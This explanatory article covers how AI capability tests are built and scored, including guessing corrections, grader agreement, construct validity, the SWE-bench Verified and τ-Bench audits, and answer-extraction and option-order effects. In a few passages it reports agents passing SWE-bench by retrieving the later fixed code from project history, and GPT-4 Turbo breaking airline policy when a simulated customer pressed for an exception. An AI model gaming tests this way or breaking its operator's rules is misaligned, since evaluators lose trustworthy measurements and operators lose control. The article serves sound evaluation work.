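# Methods for evaluating AI capabilities: binary, multiple-choice, keyword, model-graded and human-reviewed tests

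## What a capability test consists of, and five ways to score it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, collects its responses and decides which count as successes. Most of these tests now concern large language models, which take in text and reply with text. The tasks range from school arithmetic to medical licensing questions and errors in computer code. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and businesses use them to decide whether it can take over a particular job, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*.

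Evaluators commonly decide what counts as a success in one of five ways. A binary test has two possible answers, such as yes or no, or checks whether an output meets a single condition. A multiple-choice test offers a short list of options. A keyword test searches the response for a word or figure that a correct answer should contain. A model-graded test uses a second language model to judge the response. In human review, a person reads and scores the response.

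This list is not based on a standard taxonomy, and other writers divide the methods differently. OpenAI's introduction to its Evals framework describes two methods, checking the answer with code and having a model inspect it. Manning's *Common approaches to model evaluation*, an appendix to a textbook, lists four: multiple choice, verifiers, leaderboards and LLM judges (the usual name for models that grade other models). The five-way list is useful for someone building a test, though it combines two separate decisions.

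### From item to score

The smallest unit of a test is the item, which is one question or task together with its target. The target is the stored correct answer or the guidance on what counts as correct. For example, the question might be "A substance has a half-life of 8 days. What fraction remains after 24 days?" Half of whatever is present decays every 8 days, so the amount halves three times in 24 days, and the target is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

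A template usually turns each test item into a prompt. For a multiple-choice test, it might add four lettered options and an instruction to end with the word "ANSWER" and a letter. The evaluator also sets the model version, the amount of randomness in its word choice, the tools it can use, and how long its response can be. Carro and colleagues rightly count these conditions as part of the test, since a model may score differently on the same items with a calculator than without one.

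The model may write a paragraph of working before it gives a letter, so a program has to find the final answer in that paragraph. This step is called answer extraction. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, a reference page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes a function that looks for the "ANSWER" marker and takes the letter, word or rest of the line that follows. The grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then turns the response into a score. Here a program compares the extracted B with the stored B and records a 1.

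After the last item, the evaluator combines the scores, usually into accuracy, the share of items the model got right. A model that gets 140 of 200 items right has an accuracy of 70%, with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so another 200 items of the same kind could easily give 66% or 74%. Inspect reports a standard error alongside most of its scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

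Small runs are especially easy to misread. In the worked example in OpenAI's guide to its hosted evaluation service, a model sorts support tickets into Hardware, Software or Other, and a program checks each reply against a human label. The model gets all three test items right, but random guessing would do the same one time in 27.

### The form of the answer and the choice of grader

Binary and multiple-choice tests require a structured answer, chosen from a fixed set such as yes/no or the letters A to D. Keyword checks, model grading and human review are ways of scoring, used mostly for open answers, which the model writes in its own words. Carro and colleagues therefore describe the form of the response and the evaluator under separate headings.

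The question format and the scoring method are separate decisions, so a test can combine them in different ways. An evaluator can set a multiple-choice question, have a program score the letters, and have a person read the working behind each wrong answer. A model grader can read a rambling reply to a yes/no question and decide whether it means yes or no. The word "binary" is ambiguous because it can describe either the answer (yes or no) or the score (pass or fail). For example, a human reviewer who marks a long essay "pass" is giving a binary score, even though the essay question wasn't binary.

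Benchmark builders mix scoring methods. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, 17.1% used a model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 40.7% relied on exact matching alone, 3.1% on model judges alone and 1.8% on human ratings alone. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it probably understates how common model grading is now.

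Restricting the possible answers makes a test easier to score. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains this with sets. Every question has a set of correct responses, and the grader has to decide whether a given response belongs to it. If the set has one member, a program can compare two strings of text. For an open question the set may be enormous, and might include "1/8", "12.5%" and "an eighth of what you started with". Multiple choice shrinks the set to a single option. That makes scoring trivial, but it also changes the task, because the model has to tell one correct option from several wrong ones instead of producing the answer.

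A model grader can score answers to open-ended questions. It may compare the response with a reference answer, which is known to be correct, or it may have to judge correctness without one. Chandak and colleagues distinguish these tasks because a grader with a reference answer can often mark responses to a question it could not solve itself.

### One item in five forms

The half-life question can be written as any of the five types. The binary version is "A substance has a half-life of 8 days. Does 1/8 of it remain after 24 days? Answer yes or no." The target is "yes".

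The multiple-choice version keeps the original question and adds the options A 1/3, B 1/8, C 1/6 and D 1/4, with B as the target. Each wrong option, or distractor, matches a specific mistake. A model that divides 8 by 24 gets 1/3, one that multiplies 2 by 3 instead of multiplying three twos together gets 1/6, and one that halves only twice gets 1/4. A wrong letter therefore suggests which mistake the model made, but doesn't prove it, because the model may have guessed.

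In the keyword version, the model answers freely instead of choosing from options, and a program searches the response for "1/8". A careful builder would also have the program accept "0.125", "12.5%" and "one eighth".

The question can stay just as open for model grading. The grader receives the question, the response and the reference answer, 1/8, and checks whether the response agrees with that answer. The builder may add a rubric that gives written criteria for each score, such as one point for finding that 24 days is three half-lives and one for the fraction. A human reviewer can work from the same question, response and rubric, and can also write down where the reasoning went wrong.

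| Type | Form of the answer | Grader | Person needed for each score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Yes/no, or an output that meets a condition or fails it | Program | No |
| Multiple choice | One option from a fixed list | Program | No |
| Keyword | Open, usually short | Program | No |
| Model-graded | Open | Language model | No |
| Human review | Any | Person | Yes |

The last column concerns only scoring. Someone still has to write the items and check that the targets are correct. Carro and colleagues distinguish the annotator, who labels the test data before the run, from the evaluator, who assesses the model's output. A multiple-choice test that runs unattended overnight may require weeks of annotation beforehand.

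### The same types in Inspect and OpenAI Evals

Two widely known pieces of evaluation software have ready-made parts for four of the five types.

| Type | Inspect scorer | OpenAI Evals template |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | `match()` or `exact()` | Match |
| Multiple choice | `choice()` | Match |
| Keyword | `includes()` | Includes |
| Model-graded | `model_graded_qa()`, `model_graded_fact()` | fact, closedqa, battle |
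| Human review | None; people can edit scores afterwards | None; human labels can check a model grader |

The five types don't match Inspect's scorers exactly. Inspect's `match()` looks for the target at the end of the response unless the evaluator specifies another position, so "1/8 of the substance remains" would fail under the default setting. `exact()` requires the whole response to equal the target. Inspect also has a scorer for mathematical equivalence, which handles fractions and percentages and would suit the half-life item better than any text comparison. UK AISI's *Scorers* also lists text similarity as a general form of scoring, which gives partial credit for overlapping words and fits none of the five types.

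Neither tool offers human grading as a standard option. In OpenAI's framework, people instead help check the model that does the grading. According to OpenAI's guide to building an evaluation, which Spice AI reproduces, contributors of model-graded tests should supply human labels showing the verdicts the grader should have reached. A second run then measures how often the grader matched those labels, and a good grader should score close to 1.0.

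The name "OpenAI Evals" covers two products. The open-source framework, which contains the templates, is still available from OpenAI as a Python package. OpenAI has discontinued the other product, a hosted service on its platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists an announcement on 3 June 2026, read-only access from 31 October, and shutdown of the dashboard and programming interface on 30 November. OpenAI's older advice to prefer the hosted service is therefore obsolete. The company now recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool that runs tests from a configuration file. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026) tells users to validate any grader they rebuild there, especially model graders, before relying on it.

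### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a response that is scored correct but does not show the capability being tested. A false fail is a response that is scored wrong even though the model did what the item asked.

The keyword version of the half-life item can produce both false passes and false fails. A response of "1/80" is wrong but passes because it contains the characters "1/8". A response of "12.5 per cent" is right, but it fails unless the builder included that spelling. Answer extraction also causes false fails. A model may work out the fraction correctly and choose B, but omit the "ANSWER" line. Inspect gives such a response the same zero as a wrong answer and attaches a reason code for an invalid format, so the difference doesn't show in the accuracy figure alone.

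A model can pass wrongly even when the grader makes no mistake. If it picks B at random, the program correctly records a match, but the score doesn't measure what the model knows about radioactive decay. The target can also be wrong. If the item's author had stored C by mistake, every model that knew the physics would fail and every model that multiplied 2 by 3 would pass. For open answers, the wording of the grading guidance matters as much as its accuracy. UK AISI typically refines the question and guidance together over several rounds of testing to avoid both false passes and false fails.

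### Correcting a score for guesses

The chance level is the score that random guessing would earn, which is 50% on yes/no items, 25% on items with four options, and 10% on items with ten. A raw score of 70% therefore means different things on different tests.

The usual correction follows from a simple model of the test-taker. Suppose it knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. If c is the chance level, its expected score is p = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives

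k = (p − c) / (1 − c).

With two options, a score of 70% becomes (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5, or 40%. With four options it becomes 60%, and with ten options 67%.

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* applies this formula to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. In its example, a model scores 70% on murder mysteries with two answer options and 40% on a placement task with five. The correction changes these scores to 40% and 25%, which halves the gap. For mathematics problems where the model must write out the answer, Hugging Face sets the chance level at zero.

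The chance level isn't always one divided by the number of options. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, includes items on which the model marks each of four statements true or false and earns a quarter of a point for each correct mark. Guessing earns half a point on average, so a score of 0.5 shows no ability, whereas 0.5 on questions with four options and one correct answer is well above chance.

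Evaluators also differ on how to treat scores below chance. Hugging Face raises them to zero, while *FactoryBench* and *MuseBench* (2026), a test of audiovisual arts understanding, keep them negative. *MuseBench* corrects each item separately. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer loses a third of a point if the item has four options or a whole point if it has two. Keeping the negative values seems better, because if an evaluator raises below-chance subtest scores to zero before averaging, a model that guesses throughout will end up with a positive score.

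The formula assumes blind guesses, but models often guess better than that. A model that can rule out 1/3 and 1/4 but can't decide between 1/8 and 1/6 will be right half the time, and its corrected score will be 33%. That score could reflect partial knowledge or test-taking skill, depending on why the model rejected the two options.

### Agreement between graders

Chance also inflates agreement between graders, which matters when deciding whether a model grader can replace a human one. Chandak and colleagues give two examples of how raw agreement misleads. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that marks every answer "correct" agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its marks give no information about which answers are correct. A grader that can assess only 60% of responses and tosses a coin for the rest reaches 80% agreement.

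Chance-corrected agreement removes the part that chance would produce. One such measure, Scott's pi, is

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. It has the same shape as the guessing correction: 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. To find Pₑ, pool the verdicts of both graders, take the share that are "correct" and the share that are "wrong", square each and add.

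Suppose two graders agree on 90 of 100 responses, and 80% of their pooled verdicts are "correct". Then Pₑ = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and π = (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. With the same 90% agreement, π would be 0.80 if the pooled verdicts were evenly split. If 95% of them were "correct", π would fall slightly below zero, because the graders would be expected to agree on 90.5% of responses by chance. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report gives only the percentage of agreement.

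Cohen's kappa, the better-known alternative, computes Pₑ from each grader's own rate of "correct" verdicts. Chandak and colleagues prefer Scott's pi because, for a fixed level of raw agreement, kappa rises as a grader's rate moves away from the true rate, so it rewards bias. The effect is tiny in the example above. If one grader marked 85 responses correct and the other marked 75, kappa would be 0.692 and pi would be 0.688. Neither measure can detect a mistake that both graders make.

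### Whether the test measures what it claims to

A test can have a correct answer key and a reliable grader and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Language-model researchers have the same difficulty with "reasoning", and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

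Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A GSM8K score supports a claim about reasoning only to the extent that the problems require that reasoning and exact match correctly measures whether they were solved.

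The half-life item shows how a link can fail. A model can pass it without understanding exponential decay, because 24 is a whole multiple of 8 and repeated halving gives the answer. After 20 days the remaining fraction is (1/2)^2.5, about 0.18, which a model that can only halve could not calculate. Bean and colleagues similarly argue that the writers of AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators, choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so good results on it would not predict performance with larger numbers.

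In their review, 78.2% of the benchmarks defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. These figures rest on expert judgement and are approximate. On a sample of 46 papers that reviewers coded twice, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52.

Format requirements are a common reason that a score reflects an unrelated skill. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required outputs in a structured format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. They recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries, so that a model that can compute a half-life but omits the "ANSWER" line isn't scored as lacking the physics knowledge.

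## Binary tests: yes/no questions and pass/fail checks

Binary tests are either yes/no questions or pass/fail checks. The main problem with yes/no questions is that a model can get about half of them right by guessing. In a pass/fail check, the model usually produces something open-ended, such as computer code, and a program runs it to see whether it works. A model is very unlikely to produce working code by guessing, so the problems with pass/fail checks are mostly flaws in the checks themselves.

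### What a 50% chance level costs

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 yes/no items right. The standard error of that score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Correcting for guesses turns the 70% into an estimate that the model knows 40% of the answers, and it stretches the error as well:

SE(k) = SE(p) / (1 − c).

When the chance level c is 50%, the standard error doubles to about 9.2 points. The 95% interval for the share of questions the model can answer without guessing is then roughly 22% to 58%.

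On 100 open questions that nobody could guess, the same model's 40% score would have a standard error of 4.9 points. Matching that precision takes 350 items on a yes/no test and about 183 on a test with four options. Guessing also narrows the gap between models' scores. A model that knows half the answers would be expected to score 75% on the yes/no test, only five points ahead of the model that knows 40%.

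Short yes/no tests are close to useless for this reason. On 20 items, about one blind guesser in 17 scores 70% or better.

### Balancing the answers

If most of the correct answers on a yes/no test are "yes", a model can score above 50% by always answering "yes". In *Q-Bench+* (2024), a test of how well models judge the visual quality of images, 62% of the yes/no questions had the answer "yes". One model, mPLUG-Owl, got 96% of the "yes" questions and 27% of the "no" questions right, for an overall score of 69.3%. A version of InstructBLIP got 80% and 50% right, for a slightly lower overall score of 68.7%. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question reverses the order, giving InstructBLIP 65.2% and mPLUG-Owl 61.3%.

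When half the correct answers are yes and half are no, a model that favors one answer when guessing gains nothing on average, because the extra points it gets on one half of the test are offset by losses on the other. The overall score therefore won't show the bias.

Current models do tend to favour one answer, but which one varies by model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes/no questions about words such as "probably" and "might", for example whether something that might happen is therefore probable. It scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on "yes" items and its accuracy on "no" items. On this measure, a model that always gives the same answer scores zero and random guessing scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, and the best reached 67.5%. The smallest Qwen 3 model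 answered about 94% of the "yes" items correctly but under 10% of the "no" items, a bias hidden by its overall accuracy of 54.8%. The smallest Gemma 4 model strongly favoured "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from the same developer, had mild biases in opposite directions.

Hasan and colleagues switched off written reasoning wherever possible, so their figures probably overstate the problem for a model that works through the question first.

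Earlier work pointed to a general bias towards "no". *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias of this kind on yes/no datasets in every model tested. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) rewrote questions about legal texts that had two named options, such as "valid" or "void", as yes/no questions. In English, the answer equivalent to the second option became 31% to 203% more common across five models. Braun concluded that models prefer the word "no" whatever it means, partly because "no" also seemed common in answers to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

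That last step is doubtful. A "no" to the "disagree" question means "valid", the first option, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often models had originally chosen the second. All five models said "no" less often than they had originally chosen the first option. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose the first option 2,915 times in the original format but said "no" to the "disagree" version only 1,390 times. The English results therefore look more like a shift towards the second option than a preference for a particular word. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

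A plain yes/no question can't separate these explanations, because the verdict, the word and the word's position in the prompt all change together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them independently in 1.35 million trials on ten recent models in 23 configurations. Every configuration showed at least one kind of bias. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 away from the word "yes" and 0.21 away from whichever option came first. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased when Huang flipped the question, but had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict that appeared only when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no".

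Huang used moral dilemmas, which have no stored correct answer. A bias toward one answer should matter most when the model is undecided, so the effect sizes don't carry over to a physics question that the model can solve. A simple precaution for a capability test is to write "answer yes or no" in half the prompts and "answer no or yes" in the other half.

### Asking the statement and its negation

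A stronger precaution is to ask each question in two forms, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no", and to give credit only when the model gets both right. For the half-life item, these could be "Is it true that 1/8 of the substance remains after 24 days?" and "Is it false that 1/8 of the substance remains after 24 days?" *MME* (2023), a test for models that read images, similarly has one "yes" question and one "no" question for each picture.

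| How the model answers | Items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% |
| "Yes" four times in five, at random | 50% | 16% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 100% |

If a model guesses "yes" with probability y, it gets both halves of a pair right with probability y(1 − y), which is at most a quarter. The three guessers in the table have the same item accuracy but different pair accuracies.

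Pairing protects against a bias toward one answer, but it doesn't make the test more precise. With 100 questions arranged as 50 pairs, the model that can answer 40% and guesses the rest at random should get 55% of the pairs right. After correcting for a chance level of 25%, the standard error is about 9.4 points, slightly worse than before. The correction can also overshoot. If the model answers "yes" to all the questions it can't answer, it gets exactly 40% of the pairs right, none of them by luck, but the correction would still cut the estimate to 20%. It is better to report the raw pair score together with separate accuracies for the "yes" and "no" questions.

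Larger groups reduce the score expected from guessing even further. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) sorts 400 binary items into 80 sets of five and gives credit only when all five answers in a set are correct, which lowers that score to about 3%. This scoring is severe, since a model that gets each item right 90% of the time, independently, would get credit for only 59% of the sets.

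The second question needs careful wording because negation can itself cause errors. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Llama 3.1 got 95.5% of positive prompts right but only 54.6% of negative ones, and three other models also did worse on negative prompts. Hasan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Some of those wrong answers may be reasonable in ordinary English. "Is it not correct that 1/8 remains?" can be a request for agreement, and a person who agrees will say "yes".

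Hasan and colleagues compared five wordings and found the smallest gap, 12.5 points, with "Is it true that" and "Is it false that". A test builder who isn't testing negation can avoid it by changing the fact instead, for example by asking whether 1/8 remains and then whether 1/4 remains.

### Checks that run the answer

The half-life question can also become a programming task, in which the model writes a function called `remaining` that takes a half-life and a number of days and returns the fraction left. A test program calls the function with 8 and 24 and checks that it returns 0.125, then calls it with 8 and 20 and checks that it returns a number close to 0.177. These small automatic checks on a piece of code are called unit tests.

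Executing the answer like this is the strongest automatic test available when the task allows it. The model can use a power, a logarithm or a loop, and its explanation can be long, short or missing. The check depends only on what the code does, so the builder doesn't have to foresee every form of a correct answer, and a wrong answer can't pass because it is fluently worded. Guessing almost never passes. The same approach works wherever a program can inspect the result of a task, such as a changed booking in a database.

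The accuracy of the result then depends on the tests. If the builder tests only the 24-day case, a function that always returns 0.125 will get a false pass. If the test program calls the function `decay_fraction` but the instructions never mention that name, correct solutions that use another name will stop with an error and get a false fail. Both faults have appeared, in less obvious forms, in the best-known coding benchmarks.

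### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 items taken from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on a real report of a problem that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, or set of code changes, that solves the problem. The patch passes only if the patched code passes every one of a set of tests that the model doesn't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken the rest of the program.

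OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 items from the original SWE-bench and keeping the sound ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 23 February 2026, reports a second review of 138 of the 500 items (27.6%). OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these items consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported.

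They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5% of the items, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct patches that differed from the original fix in details of how it was written. One item's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered work that wasn't in the problem report. One such item came from a patch that fixed three problems, but the model gets a description of only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

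The 59.4% applies only to items that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and faulty tests are more common among such items. The faulty items number about 82, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. A capable model with no inside knowledge might therefore have stopped improving at around 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some items in SWE-bench Verified, so they had seen at least part of the benchmark in training. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, although the problem description didn't, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added such a parameter around that version. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and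 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* results page "Flawed".

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false passes in the benchmark that OpenAI had audited for false fails. They wrote tests for code that the existing tests never reached, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. According to slides for *SWE-ABS*, 46% of the errors were wrong logic and 29% were incomplete fixes, where the patch repairs the main case but misses related ones. The new tests can also be too narrow, so a few of the rejected patches may have been correct, but a few such mistakes would not account for a drop of more than 16 points.

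In February OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. It retracted that advice in July, after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* led it to estimate that about 30% of the 731 public items were broken. The faults were again of both kinds. For 9.4% of the benchmark, weak tests were the problem that human reviewers most often named as the main one, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an item whose tests preserve the original programmer's mistake. The function should return "true" when a value is not in a list, but the tests expect "false", so a model that follows the instructions fails.

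Both benchmarks use tests from the history of real projects. Programmers wrote each test to check one particular change, so they had no reason to allow for other solutions.

### What a pass or a fail leaves out

A pass/fail score has further limits when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need to read the record of those steps, because the final score can be misleading about what the model can do, how useful it would be and how safely it works. Agents on SWE-bench have passed by finding the later, repaired version of the code in the project's history. Other agents have failed because the evaluator's setup lacked a tool. A coding agent scores zero whether it makes a small syntax error or deletes a whole branch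 of a project's code.

In their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 items in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer. The agent has to follow a policy document and make the right changes in a database. They found faults in 25 of the items. In nine, the stored answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. They scored agents by pass^5, the share of items on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts. Removing the faulty items raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

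The faulty items had therefore cut measured performance by nearly half. Judging from the averages, agents passed the faulty items less than 2% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with items that nearly every agent failed, so removing faulty ones was certain to raise the score. The exact count of faulty items also depends on judgement. A separate review by Amazon flagged 24 items, and the two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50, giving a Scott's pi of about 0.64. Both teams still concluded that about half the benchmark was unsound.

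Scores on the sound items also hid differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but on 13 items where the customer pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break them.

Requiring five successes also shows how consistent an agent is, which a single run can't. Suppose two agents both pass 70% of their attempts. If one always passes the same 70% of items, its pass^5 is 70%. If the other has a 70% chance on every item, its pass^5 is 0.7⁵, or 17%. A user could plan around the first agent's failures because they are predictable, but couldn't fully rely on the second agent for any item. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US government guidance on benchmarks, Princeton researchers therefore ask for repeated runs of each item, and they use five themselves.

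Kirgis and colleagues also cite *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. It found that about half of the passing SWE-bench solutions would not be merged. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and it is merged when the project's maintainers accept it.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing where they came from. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them, so METR scored the models against that baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 points below the benchmark score.

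Some of the rejected patches were false passes because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to measure. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the measured gap may be out of date.

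### When to use a binary test, and signs of a bad one

Yes/no questions suit tasks that are two-way decisions, such as whether a contract clause is valid, provided the test's builder can write several hundred balanced items or pairs. They are a poor test of whether a model can produce an answer, because recognising that 1/8 is right is easier than calculating it. An executable check is better whenever a program can test the outcome. If quality matters as well as function, someone also has to review the work that passes.

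A builder can test an executable check before using it on any model by running four submissions through it: the reference solution, no change, a plausible wrong solution, and a correct solution written differently. Only the first and last should pass.

Once results come in, the useful signs of flawed items are mostly patterns across items and models. Kirgis and colleagues looked for items with success rates below 5% and for items that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) treats a 10% pass rate from blind guessing as a moderate problem. Guessing exceeds that rate on single yes/no items and on pairs, and falls below it only on larger groups.

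| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is much more or less common among the answers than among the targets | The model leans towards one answer | Report accuracy on each answer separately |
| Item accuracy is well above 50% but few pairs are right | A lean, or trouble with the negated wording | Reword the second question without "not" |
| The score moves when only the wording changes | The model is reacting to the phrasing | Use several wordings and report the spread |
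| Almost every model fails an item, or stronger models fail it more | A wrong target or tests that are too strict | Check the item before blaming the models |
| A model supplies a detail that the tests need and the instructions omit | The model met the solution in training | Replace the item with an unpublished one |
| A deliberately wrong solution passes | The tests cover too little | Add tests for the missing cases |

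## Multiple-choice tests

Many of the best-known tests of knowledge are multiple-choice. MMLU has about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary to professional level. GPQA is a smaller set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions.

Multiple-choice tests are popular because a program can score each answer by comparing two letters, and rescoring the same replies gives the same result. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* says that MMLU was designed without open answers because they are harder to grade.

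Multiple-choice tests save money only on grading. Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer replies when they can see options. The models usually solve the problem first, and if their answer isn't listed, they try again or check each option. Across 17 models, a multiple-choice run cost about as much as asking the same questions without options and paying for a second model to grade the answers.

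### Ways to run an item

The usual method is to show the question with lettered options and have the model write a letter.

An evaluator who can see a model's probabilities can score a multiple-choice question without a written reply. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the evaluator can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D and take the highest. This is quick and always produces an answer, though it may differ from the one the model would have written. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two sometimes disagreed, and in those cases the written answers were more robust to reordering the options. Another version shows the model only the question and measures how probable each option is as a continuation. Neither version lets the model work through the problem before it answers.

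The evaluator can also show one option at a time and ask whether it is correct. The model gets credit only if it accepts the right option and rejects all the others. With four options, a model that tosses a coin each time succeeds once in 16 attempts on average. A blind guesser does best by accepting each option with probability 1/4, which succeeds 1/4 × (3/4)³ of the time, or about 10.5%.

The test format affects the score. Chandak and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. It got about 52% right when it had to write the answer itself and about 50% when it judged each option separately, though it often got different problems right under the two methods. Ordinary multiple choice gave a significantly higher score.

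Judging options separately also fails on some kinds of item. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had four models rate each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. Whether an answer counted as correct depended on a tie for the highest rating on 4.9% of MMLU items for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. On the 78 items in the sample with options that make no sense alone, such as "all of the above", the models scored 12 to 23 points lower than with the usual method.

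A small change to the prompt can affect a model's score. When Hanna and Feng asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason before choosing an answer, its MMLU score rose from 81.8% to 89.1%.

### Finding the letter in the reply

A program that is strict about extracting the answer letter can badly underrate a good model. *TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) tested ten models on questions about data that change over time, such as heart rates and share prices. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34% on four-option questions, not far above chance, but about 60% on open answers. The other nine models all scored lower on open answers than on multiple choice. Wang and colleagues attribute o3-mini's gap to format, because it often wrote out its reasoning without giving a single letter, and the program scored any reply it couldn't read as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly led GPT-4o on multiple choice, but GPT-4o came first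 on open answers.

A limit on reply length can do similar damage. In a run of GPQA Diamond described in *The Metanym Game* (2026), each reply could have at most 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words. Gemini 3.1 Pro often ran out of space before it reached the answer line. The scoring program found no letter in 103 of the model's 198 replies and marked them wrong, which left 82 correct answers, or 41%. Of the 95 replies with a letter, 86% were right. The testers then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and repeated the questions that had produced no letter, and only 13 replies still lacked one.

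*Promptception* (2025) describes a common way to extract answers from replies. A program first searches for the letter, and if it finds none, a small language model reads the reply and identifies which option the tested model chose. The small model must be able to return "no answer", or it may supply a choice that the tested model never made. Evaluators should also report the number of unreadable replies separately from wrong ones.

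### The order of the options

If the evaluator moves 1/8 from B to C in the half-life item, a model that can solve the item should change its letter from B to C. Models often fail to do this. Hanna and Feng gave four models 1,140 MMLU items, rotated the options through every position, and counted a flip whenever the content of a model's choice changed in at least one rotation.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU items | Items with a flip |
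|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 55% |

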